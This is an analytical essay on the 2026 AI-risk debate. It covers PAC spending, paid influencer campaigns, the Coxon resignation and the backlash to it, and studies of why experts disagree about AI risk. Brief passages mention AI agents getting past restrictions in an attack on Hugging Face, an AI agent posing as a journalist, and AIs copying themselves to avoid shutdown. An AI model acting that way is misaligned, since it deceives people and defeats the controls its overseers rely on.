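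Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar charge, describing safety evaluators as a partisan class posing as neutral experts. It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government. This may matter to readers deciding whether to trust METR's judgment on policy, but neither fact shows a mistake in its measurements.

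### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry's best-known political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *The Influence Machine* reports a later total of over $140 million in contributions and commitments, and also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as a donor.

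Its leaders, Vlasto and Moffat, describe it as a defence. They told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that their group would be the counterforce, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The safety side did build its own political committees, and by election day those committees and their allies had spent more. The table uses figures from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which took the spending data from a tracker of federal election filings.

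| | For lighter regulation | For safety rules or curbs on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Main groups | Leading the Future and its affiliates | Public First, Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
| Large sources of money | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm; also AI workers and teachers' unions |
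| Election spending to 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Some of the $44.4 million came from groups that Gage calls AI populists, who worry more about who controls AI than about losing control of it. The figure for the Brockmans may also need correcting, because Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. That may have been a further donation rather than the one Gage lists. Hashim used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Tarbell publishes Transformer, which ran the article and also runs the tracker, but anyone can check the filings.

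Very little of this money was for arguing with programmers. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Election totals are also a bad guide to how much online persuasion a group can afford. One industry-backed campaign has offered $5,000 a video, and at that price the money spent against Bores would have bought 1,640 videos.

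### Paid posts and disguised accounts

That offer came from an agency working for Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. Obsolete quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's AI. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The posts they were offered money to make were about China, not safety advocates.

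Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which Philip Dowdell published on 16 November 2026, includes examples of attacks on "AI doomers". Dowdell concludes that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles, most of which were favourable to the AI industry. He traced the campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays people for the clicks or sign-ups they produce. The influencers' links usually passed through a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign before opening the article. Many of the final links named Urban Legend as the source of the visit.

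Such codes are much better evidence than similar wording, because two people who agree can easily write the same thing but are unlikely to use the same company's tracking system by accident. One influencer also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to Urban Legend. Dowdell has no payment records for the individual posts, which is why he says "likely". Urban Legend declined to comment.

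He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI among more than 8,000 tracked posts, most of them unrelated to AI. The most common messages were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, who publishes Dossier and has accused safety advocates of forming a well-funded network. He is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a well-funded political group linked to Sacks.

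The evidence about disguised accounts is weaker. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* describes a meme page called "Doomers are dumb", which appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate. Around the time the group began campaigning publicly, the page started posting constantly about AI and quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who started posting about AI the same day. The shared start date suggests that the two accounts were connected, but it is weaker evidence of who ran them, and many other meme pages must have appeared within ten days of the filing.

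The Wire by Acutus, a news site, had 94 articles and no named editors. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that "Michael Chen", who emailed the group for comment on "anti-AI radicalism", was an AI agent. PauseAI, one of the site's targets, relies on Model Republic for the claim that the site's ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI. Obsolete describes a link through Build American AI, which had paid a contractor that used AI journalists.

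Safety groups work on their message too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Bay Area gathering where Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, joined a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about an AI catastrophe. ControlAI has openly sponsored YouTube videos about the danger. When a sponsor is named, viewers can discount the message if they want to, which they can't do when the payment is undisclosed.

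### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, nearly all of it at OpenAI. TechSpot reports that he joined Anthropic in July 2026, though by other accounts he worked there for about four months. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the decade ended.

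He expected the usual reply, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said senior people softened their words in public but told him privately that they were afraid. He thought OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic had, but that it believed nobody else would act responsibly, so it had to win the race.

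His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Alongside his estimate of extinction risk, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Paul Christiano, who was about to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, warned of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

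Fortune (2026) counts this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023. This time, a senior safety researcher still employed by the company publicly backed the warning. By 25 September the thread had 173 million views.

The BBC spoke to people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some of them responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

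Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety research company, thought people were joking partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone was so old. AI workers hadn't just realised it the previous week, he said. A funded campaign isn't needed to explain the jokes, since these people had heard the argument for years and at least one of them works on preventing harm from AI.

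### The backlash

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argued in The Free Press that effective altruists were behind the panic over AI and wanted to take control of the technology away from ordinary Americans. He cited Bankman-Fried as a warning that the movement's language can hide self-interest. The Free Press's editors presented his essay as a counterweight to warnings they had published from Daniel Kokotajlo and the historian Niall Ferguson, according to the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal. Palantir sells AI software, so Sankar has an interest in the outcome, but the editors' wish to publish an opposing view is enough to explain why they ran the essay.

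President Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and spoke over Huang's phone to the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of the All-In podcast. He told the audience that the robots would not take over and that the whole thing was a hoax. On his platform, Truth Social, he compared fears of AI destroying humanity to claims of Russian election interference and to his impeachments.

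The backlash also came from outside the right. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, written for her feminist newsletter, Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". She and Sankar would probably agree on little else about AI companies, and her reasons were the familiar ones about hype and present harms.

Others called Coxon's resignation a "psyop" (psychological operation). Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) translates one speaker's case for this from a podcast, apparently All-In. The speaker said that Coxon's account had almost no followers or earlier posts, yet Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project all shared the thread in its first 15 minutes. He said Tallinn funded all three safety organisations. He also said the Wall Street Journal had published its article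 a few minutes before the thread, and concluded that somebody must have briefed the newspaper in advance.

Pirate Wires, a news site about technology and politics, then reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been working with Coxon. The site had an email from 9 September, the day after the thread, in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview. That same day Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all."

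RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argues that the email contradicts him. Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and that he afterwards gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. The email is compatible with that denial, but hard to reconcile with "not at all". Neither he nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' questions.

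The report is good evidence that Coxon had professional help with publicity, and people who took him for a lone whistleblower have some reason to feel misled. But the firm, DEY., was promoting a warning he had already given. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report doesn't show he made anything up. DEY. has also worked for both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who disagree sharply about AI risk, so its client list isn't evidence of a single shared agenda.

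The group chat also can't directly account for the size of the audience. If each of its ten members had brought in a million views, which is a generous estimate, that would be about 6% of the thread's 170 million. Early promotion can lead to much wider sharing, but millions of strangers still had to find the thread interesting. Coxon's finances also don't fit the theory well. He left before his Anthropic shares vested and still owns shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments did what he wants.

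### Johnston's investigation

On 25 September Johnston made the reverse accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR.

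| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks rose sharply after Coxon's resignation | Counts of posts by date and by line of attack | Documented for the accounts he chose |
| People tied to the industry and the White House produced much of the backlash | The affiliations of the busiest accounts | Many of the ties are public, but he gives no share of all hostile posts |
| The attacks were a concerted campaign | Similar messages at about the same time | Inferred |
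| Some tabloid articles look planted | How they read | A suspicion |
| The effort was working in many ways | The White House and politicians repeated the message | No measurement of anyone's opinion, and the White House is also on his list of promoters |

Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the argument and then asked who ran them. People with political jobs post about politics all day, so they would dominate such a list even if thousands of ordinary users had posted the same opinion once each. A random sample of all replies to Coxon's thread would give a better estimate of how much people with political jobs contributed.

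An uncoordinated reaction would also have produced a sudden rise, because critics had something new to criticise. Johnston himself thinks Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for outside evaluators, probably caused the attacks on METR. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, among them Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson.

His account of who was involved is more useful. It lists the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, along with Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Readers can reasonably treat posts from these sources as advocacy, and some of them hardly hide it. Nonzero describes how Build American AI's executive director, Leamer, used his own account to portray critics of AI negatively, including the people at Senator Sanders's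 event on existential risk. Leamer is paid to advance the industry's case, but posting from his own account is different from secretly hiring a stranger to post.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, and Model Republic's site directs readers to the Midas Project's accounts. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

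Johnston (2026) had made a similar inference before, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, where he took suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers as a hint of a coordinated effort against a bill on chip exports. Ten months later, Dowdell's tracking codes made it more plausible that such campaigns exist, but they don't show that the September backlash was one.

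### Whether any campaign changed opinions on technical forums

Model Republic's investigations document what people posted, and sometimes who probably paid. To show an effect on a technical forum, researchers would also need evidence that its members saw the campaign and wrote or believed something different because of it.

Dowdell's links would make this partly testable, because they show when each campaign ran. Suppose comments calling safety advocates a cult rise from 2% to 5% of the discussion on a forum where people shared the paid articles, and from 2% to 4% in the same week on a similar forum where nobody shared them. That week's news would then explain about two points of the increase, and the campaign at most about one. Researchers could also survey the same members before and after a campaign, since it might make people comment more without changing their minds. They could study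 the effect of the safety side's money in the same way, for example by comparing reporters' articles before and after a Tarbell fellowship with those of colleagues who never had one.

No reporting on either side includes such a test. The evidence suggests that industry campaigns could at most have added to hostility that already existed. Cegłowski gave his talk in 2016, machine-learning researchers mocked OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019, and Yampolskiy had a collection of insults by 2021, all years before Leading the Future existed. The toxicity that Zhang and colleagues measured on Reddit also stayed within its usual range after Leading the Future began campaigning in late 2025, though most of the posts they studied were about art and copyright.

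Public opinion was moving against the industry. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found in September 2026 that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, and that 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Most voters aren't programmers, so a campaign could still have had more success on Hacker News.

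The attack on METR would be a good place to look for an effect. Few people outside AI had heard of the organisation before September 2026, so researchers could find the earliest posts that called it partisan and check whether commenters on technical forums repeated the claim from accounts with industry ties or reached it independently.

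## What the two sides disagree about, and whether argument changes minds

People would still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody paid for posts and every forum had excellent moderators. How that disagreement might end depends on what it is about. People can settle a dispute over facts by checking the evidence and a dispute over a forecast by waiting, but a dispute over values can continue even when everyone accepts the same evidence.

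### Taking arguments apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the arguments guests made in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and executives. AI models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises supporting them. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. Because speakers leave out what they consider obvious, the models also supplied any unstated premises an argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

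This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. The models classed 87 of those as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 combinations (87 × 106). The researchers dropped the 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182.

The models classified each pair of conclusions by whether one person could consistently hold both. For conclusions about extinction, they classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as inconsistent, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. This suggests that optimists and pessimists about extinction do disagree, rather than merely talk past each other.

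The models then identified the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a "root" disagreement if it didn't depend on another clash. The table compares how common each kind of premise was with how often it caused a root disagreement. The examples are invented, and the figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
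|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Training on human writing gives an AI human values | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI will outperform every scientist by 2035 | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | AI agents have broken into a company | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | A small risk of extinction is worth taking to cure diseases | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | A system that can't learn from experience isn't intelligent | 5.5% | 4.1% |

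Forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect made up 39% of the premises but accounted for 66% of the root disagreements. Guests constantly stated facts but disagreed about them much less often than chance would predict. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans, and optimists that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. Some optimists added that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it.

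Differences in values caused only about a ninth of the root disagreements. This is compatible with the fierce disputes over open weights, because those are about who should control software, while these guests were discussing whether a catastrophe will happen.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's argument with Yampolskiy's in detail. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He argues that engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add safeguards as the systems improve, just as they made turbojets safer over decades without starting from a general theory of safety. He also argues that people can use good AIs against any that go rogue, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable.

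Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The software would be the most complex ever written and would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could guarantee how it would behave. People can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction. He concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run.

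The models found seven clashes between these arguments. Three were root disagreements:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether good AIs could stop a rogue one before the damage became permanent (cause and effect)
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that nobody can recover from (which the models labelled a fact)

The other four depend on whether progress is gradual. For example, if it is gradual enough for engineers to learn from failures, turbojets are a better comparison than perpetual motion.

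This account of the quarrel is much clearer than three hours of conversation would be, but some of its labels are debatable. There is no record of unrecoverable AI disasters, so the "factual" question is another forecast. The comparison may also leave out a disagreement about values. LeCun says the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety. People accept flying even though nobody can guarantee that a turbojet will never fail. Koçak and colleagues point out that both men consider extinction unacceptable, but the two may still disagree about how small the chance of it has to be.

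### What a podcast can't show

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments that the models had extracted. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not with the interviews, and they didn't check the later steps, in which the models flagged premises as clashing and classified each clash. The 7,526 contradictory pairs also come from at most 193 conclusions, so they are much weaker evidence than 7,526 separate arguments. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the uncertainty of their results.

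Fridman's podcast guests also usually have two or three hours to explain themselves to a patient host, whereas a forum member who writes "it's just marketing" offers no argument about AI for a model to break down.

The guests' stated reasons may not be their real ones. A guest who dismissed the danger because he owned shares in an AI company could still cite turbojets as his reason. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people argue as they do, so their results can't refute a theory about motives. The results do show that people on both sides can defend their conclusions at length with claims that evidence could support or undermine.

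One important kind of disagreement, over what counts as a good reason, doesn't fit the five categories well. Marc Andreessen, for example, told Fridman that arguments for existential risk have no testable hypotheses and are therefore religious speculation. Koçak and colleagues concede that their categories don't separate such disagreements from those about the world.

### Eight weeks of argument

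The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, spent weeks in April and May 2023 trying to understand each other. Their disagreement about what counts as a good reason turned out to matter. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

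For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
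| Chance of AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Severe harm" in the last row includes extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Each group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 changed by about a fifth of its original value, and many participants said the arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates.

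The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century. The argument on technical forums is different, because many people there object to the idea of AGI itself.

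Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would influence them. The concerned group would worry less if several years passed without one. Even so, participants expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%.

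Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on people one trusts is reasonable when a subject is too large to check alone. But if everyone waits for their friends to change their minds first, the whole group can be slow to respond to good evidence.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants expected people to do badly once AI was much more intelligent than they were, just as many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

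In response, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned side's arguments are bound to be longer. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned side's had failed to convince people with good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. The reply has some force, because an argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being right at every step. But a 33% chance of extinction would still be alarming, and far above the sceptics' 0.12%.

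Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the participants weren't typical programmers. They also argued in 2023, before most of the evidence people now cite was available. But if dozens of hours of patient discussion changed so little, even a polite Hacker News thread is unlikely to change many minds.

### How the same evidence can widen a gap

People who agree about how strong a piece of evidence is can still end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%, as in the collaboration. Both then see evidence they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, applied earlier to companies' warnings, multiplies each person's odds by ten, which moves the sceptic to about 1% and the concerned person to about 77%. Equally strong reassuring evidence would divide their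 original odds by ten.

| | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 points |
| After alarming evidence | 1% | 77% | 76 points |
| After reassuring evidence | 0.01% | 3% | 3 points |

After the alarming evidence, the sceptic is ten times as worried as before but would still tell a forum that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The concerned person now thinks one is probable. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but the concerned person may conclude that anyone still so calm must be in denial, and the sceptic may think the concerned person has panicked.

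Real events are rarely such strong evidence, and people seldom agree on how strong the evidence is. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, showed agents getting past restrictions, but OpenAI contained them afterwards, so both LeCun and Yampolskiy could say it partly supports their view. The example still shows why more evidence might not calm the argument.

### What AI researchers believe

Superforecasters and experts connected with effective altruism are two unusual groups. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys, begun in 2016, of a much broader group, people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

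Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results of a survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

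The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The response rate was so low that these figures may not describe the field. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, and nobody knows what the nearly 18,000 who didn't respond think. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were written from a doomer's perspective. If many people refused for that reason,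 the results exaggerate the field's concern. Others may have ignored the invitation because they were tired of the subject, whatever they believe.

Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisation asks about several topics in more than one way because earlier surveys showed that small differences in wording mattered. In 2023 it asked about extremely bad outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI. This outcome can't be more likely than extinction or loss of power from AI advances of any kind, so at least some of the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to receive which question.

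Forecasts of AI progress depend on wording even more. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they put the 50% date at 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is a good reason not to take any of these numbers too literally.

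The median risk estimate doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. In an earlier round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median of 5% for a similar question, the same as in 2016, while another group of researchers had found 2%.

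### One survey, opposite headlines

A journalist could write any of the following headlines from the 2024 survey without getting a number wrong.

| Headline | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Most AI researchers think catastrophe is unlikely | 74% gave less than 25% |
| Researchers fear deepfakes more than rogue AI | 83% thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals |
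| Researchers want more work on AI safety | 72% supported this |
| Researchers are split over slowing down | 34% preferred slower development, 29% the current pace and 34% faster |

The first two headlines describe the same opinion. Someone who thinks their house has a 10% chance of burning down this year thinks it will probably survive, and still buys insurance. But on a forum, one person may quote the first headline and another the second, and each may decide that the other is misrepresenting the survey.

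Asking researchers what worries them most gives a different impression again. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, and it didn't make the top ten. More than 4,000 researchers took part, according to Portfolio. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

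Two estimates of about 10% can also refer to different risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. The AI Impacts question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Hubinger was therefore considerably more pessimistic than the median researcher.

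The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct the wording of a report after a similar confusion. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the institute's regular survey of experts, objected to a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been rapid, but reported the answer as a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say so, the probability of most of the panel saying so would be zero.

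Expecting fast progress is also different from expecting disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public 2037. Superforecasters had made up most of the sceptical group in 2023, so people who doubt that AI will kill everyone may still expect it to improve faster than the average expert does.

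### What changes minds

Safety advocates often think critics would worry more if they knew the arguments. A small study of the audience at a public talk gives this some support.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured opinions at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarized the book's case in 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist, questioned him and raised counter-arguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

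The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 61% of people didn't change their answer. The table shows how the change varied with what people had heard before. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
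| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk had the most effect on people who knew the least. This seems plausible, because someone who has heard an argument many times has already decided how much to believe it. It may also explain why threads on technical forums persuade so few people, since many members have been reading the same arguments for years.

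The study is weak evidence for anything more precise. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and was already far more worried than AI researchers are. People answered again right after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, but ten people are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

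The study also didn't measure hostility. Someone could leave such a talk still thinking extinction is very unlikely but no longer thinking Soares is a fraud, and the survey would record no change. Reducing hostility might be more useful for the quarrel on technical forums than changing people's views of the risk. The adversarial collaboration is mildly encouraging on this point, because its participants learned to describe their opponents' arguments accurately even though they didn't accept them.

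### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the resignations that followed should have helped show whether events persuade technical people more than arguments do. The best-known reactions came from individuals. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Paul Christiano's warning about loss of control. But Christiano had worked on AI safety for years, so his statement shows that someone who was already worried became more so.

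Some doubters have not changed their minds. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considers the arguments for an AI apocalypse unsound. He said that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help the leading laboratories recruit. He knows about hacking and OpenAI, so his opinion is unlikely to come from a lack of information. His remarks, made two months after the attack, include an insult and a theory about motives.

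Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll conducted soon afterwards. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Only 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

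Almost 40% of these researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which appears to cover the same poll, Sandle (2026) wrote that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both figures can be correct if the larger one also counts those who wanted to stop it.

The Cybernews survey doesn't show that the incidents changed researchers' minds. Its result can't be compared directly with the 34% who preferred slower development in 2024, because Cybernews asked a different question of different people. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and there is no sign that this one was random.

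A better test would put the same question to the same people before and after the incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to do this. In late spring, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked experts and forecasters how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face, so repeating the question would show whether the attack changed their minds. To learn about technical forums, researchers would need a similar panel of ordinary programmers, and would also have to ask them what they think of the people who give the warnings.
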